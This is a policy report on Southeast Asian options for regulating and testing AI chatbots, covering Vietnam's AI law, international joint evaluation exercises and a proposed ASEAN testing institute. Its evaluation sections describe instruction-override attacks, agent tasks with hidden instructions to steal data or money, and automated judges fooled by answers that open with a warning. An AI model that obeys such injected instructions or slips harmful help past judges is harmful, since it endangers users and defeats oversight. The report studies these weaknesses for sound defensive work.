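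Officials can demand technical files, system logs and training data during an inspection. But when providers explain their systems, they don't have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms, model parameters or trade secrets, and a company will probably argue that its training data is a trade secret. Providers of high-risk systems must cooperate with official assessments, but the law doesn't explicitly let officials test a model before its release or a version without safeguards. It also doesn't explicitly protect outside researchers who test AI systems.

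The strongest powers apply after a serious incident, which the law defines as an event during a system's operation that causes significant harm or creates a risk of it. The authorities can then order the system to be suspended, recalled or reassessed. Because the definition includes risk, the government could argue that dangerous answers to officials posing as parents count as a serious incident, but its case would be much stronger if such answers had put a child in hospital.

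The law leaves the size of administrative fines to government rules but specifies who pays compensation. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer normally pays and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. A hospital in Hanoi could therefore have to compensate a family and then pursue a company in California for the money, so it has good reason to demand Vietnamese tests before it signs a contract. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam, which gives regulators somewhere to send an order but does not guarantee that anyone will pay the fine.

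A government can block a chatbot without the company's cooperation. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised or introduced safeguards. A block can therefore get a developer to respond, at least when the harm is obvious and several governments object at once. A block over a few bad answers about paracetamol would attract less support, and blocking the chatbot's website might not affect local apps that use the same model through an API.

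Systems in operation before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The authorities can still demand a suspension before these deadlines if they determine that a system could cause serious harm. The law does not specify whether an existing chatbot counts as a new system once the company replaces its underlying model.

### What other governments require

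Few governments can compel a developer to test a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They include the European Union, South Korea, Japan and six middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, which contained 382 relevant provisions, and recorded how much legal force each had. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

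| Provisions on evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| All provisions, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| Allow or require self-assessment | 90 |
| Allow or require an independent third party | 30 |
| Give the task to a national authority | 30 |

Some provisions offer a choice between self-assessment and a third party, so they count in both rows. Safety testing is the most common kind of test, with 21 provisions, but most of these set no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If Britain's AISI had found the 12 dangerous answers, it could have published them or raised them with the company, but it could not have ordered a correction.

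The counts measure how much text exists on evaluation, so a long guideline can contribute more provisions than a short, strict law. The study, a working paper, covers written rules but not how officials use them. One Japanese interviewee said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some of the 130 non-binding provisions may have more influence than their legal status suggests.

The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as one. The abstract is right about Article 30. The article's heading, in the official English text from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the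 article supports voluntary certification with information, administrative help and money for smaller firms. The OECD also describes the certification as voluntary. Under the article, companies should try to get high-impact AI certified beforehand, but certification is not a condition of sale.

Article 32 comes closer to a duty to test. Companies whose systems were trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks themselves, then send the results to the ministry. The ministry can inspect a company and order corrections, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,000. A foreign company must appoint a local representative once its annual AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, and the maximum fine is 0.3 per cent of that amount. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced a grace period of at least a year before it would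 impose fines.

Middle-income countries have mostly proposed binding rules rather than adopted them. Of the four binding provisions that require an evaluation, only one, a Brazilian resolution on audits of AI used in the courts, comes from a middle-income country. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and in high-income Chile, would impose duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

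By this standard Vietnam's law is ambitious. For example, it requires providers to report serious AI incidents to the authorities, a binding duty that Schwab and colleagues found nowhere outside the EU. They argue that such a duty works only if it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Vietnam's law specifies a recipient (the authorities, through a national portal), a trigger and general penalties, but its deadline is only "promptly" until government rules make it more precise.

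The study included only provisions with a clear link to general-purpose AI, so it may have missed much of the law. Vietnam, for example, regulates AI systems of every kind, including chatbots, without defining general-purpose AI. The study may therefore understate the power governments have over chatbots under broader laws.

### Laws and bills in the rest of Southeast Asia

Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the sample. Its guides describe red teaming and attacks on AI applications in detail, but none requires companies to run these tests. The only firm commitment to evaluation is the government's promise to test frontier models itself. Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, published in February 2026, describes how far AI governance had progressed in most of the region's other countries.

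| Country | Rules specific to AI |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines, with a bill due in early 2027 |
| Thailand | Draft principles under revision after a 2025 consultation, with no clear date for a law |
| Indonesia | A framework that officials planned to issue as presidential regulations in early 2026 |
| Philippines | Several bills in Congress, including one from Senator Pia Cayetano in 2025 |
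| Brunei | Voluntary guide, issued in 2025 |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | National AI strategies in preparation |
| Timor-Leste | A digital strategy that does not mention AI |

Thailand's drafters spent two years adapting the EU's AI Act to local conditions. Their draft lets each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk, and Indonesia has also chosen a sectoral approach. A central bank knows better than a digital ministry how a faulty credit-scoring system can hurt borrowers. But a general chatbot that gives advice on medicines, loans and schoolwork could end up with no regulator responsible for it unless the law assigns one.

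Malaysia still has time to write testing powers into its bill. Based on Vietnam's text, useful additions would be a right to order a test by an independent body, access to the versions of the AI system that body needs, a deadline for the company's reply, and permission to publish the result.

### Purchasing, banking, data and platform rules

Governments without an AI law can use powers they already have, the simplest of which is refusing to buy a system. Japan's 2026 guideline for public purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update. Malaysia's health ministry could put similar terms in a contract for a clinic chatbot, setting a maximum rate of dangerous answers in Malay and Tamil and requiring a new test whenever the supplier changes the model. Such terms bind only companies that sell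 to the government, and a developer may give up a sale to a small buyer rather than accept them.

Bank supervisors have a different advantage because they already inspect the firms they issue guidance to. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI in the financial sector, none of which creates a statutory duty. They still classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because a bank that ignores its supervisor can expect questions at the next inspection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, wants banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The Philippine central bank could ask banks to test their chatbots in Tagalog and Cebuano before launch.

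Sector rules rarely apply directly to the model's developer. Across all the sectors studied, only 4 of 97 provisions concerned evaluating the model itself, and none of those 4 was enforceable. A bank can use a contract to pass its supervisor's demands on to a developer, but a small bank, such as a rural bank in the Philippines, has little bargaining power with a developer like OpenAI.

Data protection authorities can demand information about how a company uses personal data and, in many countries, order it to stop. In March 2023 Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer notices and new age checks. Fulcrum reports growing interest in making these authorities the main enforcers of AI rules, and describes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as the best placed in the region to do so. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no general data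 protection law. A data protection authority might have no grounds to act against the chatbot that recommended too much paracetamol, because a chatbot can give bad medical advice without misusing personal data.

Since January 2025, Malaysia has required large social media and messaging services to hold a licence. Indonesia makes digital services register with the government, and in July 2022 it briefly blocked several that had not, including PayPal and Steam. Either country could make safety tests a condition of licensing or registration for platforms that add a chatbot. However, a government with the power to withdraw a licence over dangerous medical advice can also use that power against political criticism. Published test standards and a right of appeal to a court would make that harder.

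### Whether to constrain developers at all

All these levers work on AI that people in the country already use or buy. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on such AI. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticises the hope that these countries can use their own laws to change how American companies build AI. The main example of that approach, the EU's AI Act, has been repeatedly delayed and is widely unpopular.

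Leicht also argues, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, that no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that foreign technology rules used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer true of AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the positive case that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

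Leicht writes mainly about rich allies of the United States, but most of Southeast Asia has even less power over American developers. A company could withdraw from Laos and lose almost nothing. Washington can also retaliate. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that, according to Fulcrum, discourages preferential economic cooperation with countries that threaten essential American interests. If Malaysia ignored those terms, American tariffs could return to 24 per cent. The terms do not concern chatbot tests, but a government facing that risk will think carefully before fining an American company.

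One reply is that rules on use come too late for some harms. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and that companies that later build products on the model cannot fully correct those choices. This is a good argument that someone should regulate developers, but it does not show that Vietnam's government could.

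The division between use and development is also less sharp than Leicht's argument suggests. Indonesia and Malaysia regulated only the use of Grok in their own territory, yet the company changed its safeguards. Vietnam could get a similar result by suspending a chatbot until it stopped recommending adult doses for toddlers. The company might add a filter for Vietnamese users or retrain the model for everyone, and either would protect Vietnamese children.

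A much bolder plan from Forethought, a research group, would have middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, partly by insisting on the same commercial access to frontier AI as American firms have. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. A group of large markets could realistically demand equal access, but the rest of the plan assumes bargaining power that no Southeast Asian country has alone.

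Leicht does not recommend permanent dependence either. In an interview with Reed, Leicht proposed that allied democracies jointly build their own frontier models for around $500 billion over four years. That is about Vietnam's annual GDP.

Leicht's advice therefore rules out fairly little for Southeast Asia. A government that wants to control how hospitals and schools use AI still has to test the systems they use. It would have to give up demands such as a veto over training or a right to inspect every unreleased model, but Vietnam's law includes neither.

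### Fuller documents for some markets

Developers can comply with strict rules in one market without offering the same information elsewhere. When the EU introduced its data protection law, the GDPR, many companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data. Keeping a weaker system for other countries would have saved them little, so people elsewhere gained some of the same protection. Christoph, whose argument Schwab and colleagues review, thinks AI rules work differently. The expensive part is the model, which can be identical everywhere. A company can give European customers a full risk assessment and Vietnamese customers a short summary, and keeping two sets of documents costs very little.

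The effects of rules that require a safer model are harder to confine to one market. Iradukunda, also cited in the mapping, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would probably apply those measures worldwide. That seems plausible for changes made in training, but a company can easily switch filters on in one country and off in another. Vietnam may therefore benefit from European rules on training without doing anything, but it would have to ask for the documents and check the filters itself.

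The request is also easier to grant because a company that has already written a detailed risk assessment for European regulators can send the Vietnamese government a copy at almost no cost, although it may worry about leaks. A purchasing contract could require the supplier to share any safety document it has given to another government, with trade secrets removed and a promise of confidentiality. The European assessment might contain no Vietnamese test results, so the contract should require those separately.

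## Joint testing by national institutes

A government that lacks the staff, machines or access to test a model alone can share the work with others. The main forum for this is NAAIMES, the network whose guide for outside evaluators came out in July 2026. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income member. AISI listed no new members after the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

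The network took its present name, which drops the word "safety", after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members' agreed principles, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, include testing across languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. An Indonesian official asking for a role could cite that principle. CAISI (2026), the American member, hosted the San Diego meeting and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, where Indonesia has no representative.

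The network has published three joint exercises, and Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026. All three were meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge models. The reports on the two later exercises do not identify which model got which score, so they offer little to a ministry choosing a chatbot, but they are much more useful for learning how a test can go wrong.

### The pilot of November 2024

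The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models. The institutes used them anyway to practise working together.

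On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans measured 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer and how much output it allowed. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

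A team in Manila working alone with Singapore's original settings would have published a score more than six points too low and had no reason to suspect the error. Catching such errors is the best practical argument for joint testing, and it doesn't require membership in an official network. Two universities that run the same test and exchange logs could find the same mistake.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test to see how much the wording mattered. Britain's prompt gave basic instructions and produced a score of 73.3. Singapore's included four worked examples and produced 77.5, while the American prompt gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and produced 82.7.

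The American institute ran the fourteen-language test alone. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have made the gap look larger than it was. The questions in the pilot had known answers, so nobody needed an automated judge.

### Ten languages and one judge

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were attempts to override the model's instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Testing in some languages, such as Cantonese, used only part of the set.

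The institutes translated the prompts, often by correcting a machine translation. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing platform, and had a third model judge the answers. Each institute then reviewed the answers in its own languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

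Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Attempts to override instructions succeeded most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. South Korea's institute found 127 cases in which such an attack worked in Korean or English but not both, and in 98 of them it worked in Korean. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

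Malay was the only language tested that is native to Southeast Asia, and Singapore's institute reviewed it. Some problems came from translation. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, to copy, which sounds much more innocent. A model that helped with the Malay request would not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay. The answers sometimes switched into Indonesian, and some opened with a refusal but then provided what the prompt asked for.

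The reviewers' location mattered as well as their language. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt could not test for infringement there. Reviewers in Singapore could similarly misjudge an answer about Malaysian law.

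The judge's overall rate of disagreement with people, which was highest in Japanese, hides a more serious weakness. Japan's institute published the detailed counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model:

| | Answers people found unacceptable | Caught by the judge | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 81 | 41 | 40 | 0 |
| The other model | 30 | 11 | 19 | 0 |

For the model in the upper row, the judge and the reviewers disagreed in only 10 per cent of cases about whether the answer was acceptable. But the judge missed half of the bad answers, so a government relying on it would have put the model's failure rate at 10 per cent instead of 20. Across the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

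Even these figures may overstate how well the automated judge performed. Japan's institute notes that reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced their own. Most languages also had few reviewers (Telugu had one), and the results come from a single run.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark from France's institute. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the model's hacking ability changed with the language. The summary gives no success rates.

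### Agents with simulated tools

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part exercise in which Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

Singapore's part of the joint exercise tested two models, one closed and one open-weight, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real emails or move real money. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

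Most of the tasks came from public test sets, but Kenya's institute wrote ten on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The exercise dropped Malay, so it tested no language native to Southeast Asia.

The closed model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the open-weight model 23 per cent. Not every failure involved dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in ways like these.

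Canada's institute noticed that when the agents went along with a harmful request in Farsi, they often completed only part of it, whereas in English they completed all of it. The institute concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than more careful, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. The same could happen in Khmer or Burmese, so a reassuring result in those languages may not hold for the next model.

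This time Singapore used two automated judges. The better one disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23 to 41 per cent. In one case, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the chatbot exercise, disagreement in Kiswahili had been below 5 per cent, so accuracy on short answers is little guide to how well automated judging will work with agents. Part of the increase may be due to better procedure, because Singapore now kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet from the reviewers' own.

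In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking challenges. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, which is useful for an institute that pays by the token. Technical faults were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One prompt named a file that did not exist, which caused four failures in ten attempts.

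The published report's list of key findings mixes up two models. In the report's analysis, more randomness in the output hurt model E but not model F, while the list reverses this result. An institute that copied its settings from the list would tune the wrong model.

### Who did the work

The reports describe the following division of labour:

| Exercise | Design | Running the models | Translation | Scoring and review |
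|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | US, UK, Singapore | None recorded | Known answers |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan led | Singapore; repeats by Japan and Australia | Members | One judge, then members in their own languages |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK led; France supplied a benchmark | UK | Japan, South Korea | Members reviewed logs |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore led; France and Kenya added tasks | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea | Members | Two judges, then members in their own languages |
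| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK led | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | None recorded | Success on each challenge; several members, including Kenya, analysed logs |

Adan and colleagues turned these accounts into 29 records, one for each member in each exercise, except that the United States did not take part in the agentic exercise. Seven records are empty because the pilot's report names only the three leading institutes. Of the other 22, eight describe an institute that led all or part of an exercise, and in all eight the institute also ran models. The remaining 14 describe supporting roles, only five of which included running a model. Australia had two of those five, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had one each.

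Kenya's role grew between the two exercises in which it had a documented part. In the multilingual exercise, it reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the agentic exercise, it also wrote tasks, and France was the only other supporting member to do so. But of the four supporting members that helped substantially with the design, only Kenya has no documented model runs.

Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers and analysed logs, much as Kenya did. It is far richer than Kenya but has no documented runs either. Computing costs probably do not explain this division of work. Running the 156 Kiswahili tasks once on both agents takes 312 runs, which would cost about $575 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. The staff time to set up the test would cost more, but most governments could afford that too.

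The documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. Canada may have offered its language specialists because it had good ones. Kenya may have preferred to write tasks. The leading institutes may also have wanted to run everything on one platform, with good reason after the confusion over the mathematics scores.

Official accounts differ on which countries led the agentic exercise. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders. Seah and colleagues name only Britain and Singapore. Adan and colleagues class Japan as a supporting member. They plan to interview participants, which could settle how the institutes divided the work.

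An institute that only translates and reviews gets no practice in setting up a test, finding faults in it, or repeating it when the next model comes out.

### What Indonesia should ask for

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for a fair joint testing exercise and apply them to Kenya's part in the agentic exercise. These conditions could also apply to Indonesia if the network invited it to join the next exercise.

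| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 | A request Indonesia could make |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm, including its scoring | Partly met: wrote ten tasks but did not set the scoring | To lead a part on election falsehoods and scams |
| Each participant has direct access to models and computing | Not met: no documented runs | To run that part in Jakarta |
| Written terms, lasting several years, cover access and renewal | No public record of any | A letter naming the models, the dates and who can end access |
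| Tasks reflect local risks, and people check the judges in each language | Partly met: local tasks, but judges did poorly in Kiswahili | A human check in Indonesian and Javanese before anyone uses the judges' scores |
| Participants may publish separately and reuse tasks and tools | Partly met: co-authorship, but no documented right to reuse | The right to publish its own report and repeat the test |

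Indonesia has no AI safety institute to send, but the exercises have also included what the reports call "government mandated offices", so a small unit in the digital ministry might qualify if the members agreed. The unit would not need to employ every specialist itself. For the agentic exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including its national science agency and a university institute. Indonesia could similarly draw on its universities and BRIN, its national research agency.

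The condition about leading a part of the exercise would make the results impossible to compare if every participant chose its own scoring. The pilot showed how much even small differences in method can change a score. A reasonable compromise is a common set of tasks that everyone runs in the same way, plus a separate Indonesian part with its own tasks and scoring rules.

Direct access is easy to arrange for open-weight models and for closed models that are publicly available. It is harder when a developer has given the leading institute special access, because that institute may have no right to share it. In that case, Indonesia could run the tests on the publicly available models and ask for full logs of the tests on the rest.

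Checking the judges would take work but little money. If two people each spent ten minutes on every one of 312 agent runs, they would need 104 hours between them, which would cost about $1,040 at $10 an hour. The published result should include the share of harmful behaviour that each judge caught, because a disagreement rate is not enough, as the Japanese counts show.

The network has already partly met the last condition. It published the prompts and metrics from the multilingual exercise on Moonshot for anyone to use, so Malaysia's institute could start with the Malay set after correcting words such as *menyalin*.

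If Indonesia could get only some of these terms, direct access would be the most important to secure. A team that has run the tests itself can repeat them later with its own tasks and scoring, whereas one that has only written tasks still needs someone else to run them.

Indonesia could also begin with a single partner. In June 2026, Singapore's and South Korea's institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which follows up a finding from the agentic exercise that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody attacks them. The study used only 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and covered five kinds of leakage risk. A team in Jakarta could run a test of that size in Indonesian, and a partner in Singapore or Australia could repeat it, without Indonesia first joining the network.

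## A regional body: the ASEAN AI Safety Network

Indonesia would have more weight with developers and foreign institutes if it approached them together with its neighbours. All eleven Southeast Asian countries belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. The plans so far describe an office for coordination rather than testing, although the name suggests a regional version of the network of national testing institutes.

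### From a proposal to a promised secretariat

Malaysia proposed the network at the start of its year as ASEAN's chair. The region's digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

In February 2025 ISIS Malaysia recommended starting with definitions and guidelines, then running training and pilot projects, and only then deciding on the permanent network. It warned of conflicting interests and slow deliberation, but cited ASEAN's human rights commission as a partly successful example of governments working with civil society. That example is not encouraging for testers, because governments appoint the commission's members, who decide by consensus and have no power to investigate a complaint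 against a state.

ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In its opening clause, they reaffirm a "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The same phrase appears in a joint statement that ASEAN and the United States issued a year earlier (ASEAN, 2024). Diplomats often reuse such phrases, so this is at most weak evidence of American influence on the text.

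Malaysia was due to bring a detailed proposal to the digital ministers' next meeting, in Hanoi in January 2026. Afterwards, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2026), however, the ministers welcomed the members' commitment to make the network operational but did not mention a secretariat, a budget or an approved plan. They may have approved the details separately, or they may have endorsed the idea and postponed the more difficult decisions.

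Officials have also used the word "established" loosely. The January statement calls the network "newly established". In July, ASEAN's Secretary-General said in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

By early December there was no widely reported launch. ASEAN leaders met in Manila in November, and Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) does not mention the network, though a short news item on a closing ceremony could easily leave it out. The network could still launch this year, but Malaysia had expected the office to open in early 2026, so the project is at least several months late.

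### What the network may do

The declaration makes the network voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, an analysis for civil society groups. The network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help members develop safeguards, but they do not include testing AI systems. "Coordinating research" could cover a joint test, but the members' own institutes would have to supply the testers and machines. The network could not require a developer to give access to a model, or a member to give access to a hospital's records.

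Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, an entry in a database of digital rules, also describes the network as voluntary. The database lists the entry under "design and testing standards", which could mislead a hurried reader.

Gobind has described the secretariat's work as coordinating programmes and organising joint activities, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. A few administrators could do that work, but they could not check whether an automated judge misses dangerous answers in Lao.

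Several layers of officials have authority over the network. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes a planned Governing Council of senior officials from the member states, which would give the secretariat strategic direction. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) gives the lead on AI safety to the Working Group on AI Governance, which reports to ASEAN's senior digital officials, and lists the network as a supporting mechanism. If the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur wanted to test a popular chatbot, it might therefore need the council's agreement and would probably have to consult the working group too.

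In January, ASEAN's digital ministers and Japan agreed to work together on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an "ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing". This is the most explicit plan for regional testing, and their statement (ASEAN, 2026) assigns it to the working group rather than the network. A separate partnership programme for the network focuses on capacity building. This division may not last, but it suggests that officials see the network mainly as a place for training.

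Nobody has publicly settled who will pay for the network. The declaration leaves it to the digital ministers to find a "sustainable funding model", according to CADE. ASEAN has a Digital Fund for joint projects, and the ministers approved 17 projects for 2026. Project money could pay for a workshop or a one-off test, but testers need salaries that continue after a project ends.

### What a testing institute would need

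If ASEAN built an institute that ran its own tests, 25 evaluators each working 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour would cost $2 million. Renting sixteen H100 chips all year at $2.50 an hour each would add $350,000. Running 100 agentic tasks three times each, in ten languages and on six new models, would cost about $480,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. A budget of $4 million would leave nearly $1.2 million for translators, reviewers and offices. The $4 million is less than a twentieth of what Britain's AISI has. The wages and staff numbers are assumptions, but the estimate still shows how much depends on the rule for sharing the cost.

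ASEAN's Charter requires members to contribute equally to the running costs of its main secretariat. Under the same rule, Timor-Leste would pay as much as Indonesia for a $4 million institute. The table compares equal contributions with two alternatives, using rough shares of the region's 2024 GDP.

| Member | Equal shares | Shares by GDP | One tenth shared equally, the rest by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
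| Indonesia | $364,000 | $1.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Singapore | $364,000 | $560,000 | $540,000 |
| Laos | $364,000 | $16,000 | $51,000 |
| Timor-Leste | $364,000 | $2,000 | $38,000 |

Timor-Leste would have little reason to accept equal shares, because its share of $364,000 a year would pay for nine technical staff of its own at $20 an hour. Equal shares would also limit the institute to a size its poorest members could afford. The mixed rule gives every member a stake at a price it can afford, but it makes the institute depend on Indonesia for about a third of its money. If Indonesia stopped paying after an unwelcome report, the institute would have to dismiss staff within months. Five-year funding commitments and a reserve equal to a year's spending would make that threat much weaker.

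An institute that recruited purely on experience would fill most of its posts from Singapore, and it might also hire the only people in Vientiane who know how to test AI agents. With secondments of two or three years and a guaranteed job at home afterwards, staff would take their new skills back to their own countries. The institute would still need some permanent engineers in Kuala Lumpur, because a team that changes completely every three years will keep repeating earlier mistakes.

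Sixteen chips would be enough to run most mid-sized open-weight models. Deciding where to put them is harder, because a Vietnamese hospital may be unable to send patient records to Malaysia. To audit deployed systems, the institute would therefore have to send its testers to the data. It could keep the shared machines for testing models, where the main thing to keep secret is the test questions.

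Developers would want to know who sees those questions and the answers. A company that gives the institute an unreleased model has to trust the testers and every government that can ask them for their files. With eleven governments on the council, the company would probably judge the arrangement by the member it trusts least. The institute could reassure the company by limiting access to named testers, keeping logs on its own machines, and giving the council only finished reports. A treaty could protect the institute's files from searches by the host country's police. The company should still have no veto over publication.

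Even generous contract terms might not give an ASEAN institute access to the most capable American models. The order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two of them, and no contract would override such an order. The institute would therefore be wise to start with models on general sale and open-weight models.

The right to publish would be hardest to secure. Suppose the institute finds that a chatbot promoted by a member government gives worse answers to an ethnic minority, or that a model repeats one government's account of a border dispute. The government concerned would have a strong incentive to ask for more study. A council of officials who decide by consensus could then delay the report indefinitely without voting against it.

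A workable rule would let the council approve the year's subjects but leave publication to the director, who would print members' comments beside the findings. Members might accept this more readily if the institute examined their own public systems only at their request. That limit would be a serious drawback, since the governments that most needed an audit would be the least likely to ask for one. The institute could still test foreign models without a member's request, and a regional institute has its clearest advantage in those tests.

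### AMRO and the regional cyber team

Southeast Asian countries already belong to one institution that examines its members. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), in Singapore, employs economists to look for signs of financial trouble in ASEAN countries, China, Japan and South Korea. It supports a $240 billion arrangement through which these countries can lend each other foreign currency in a crisis.

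Governments opened AMRO in 2011 as a company under Singapore law, and it became an international organisation under its own treaty in 2016. A testing institute could follow this precedent by starting as a company or as part of a university, then hiring staff and publishing work while diplomats negotiated its treaty.

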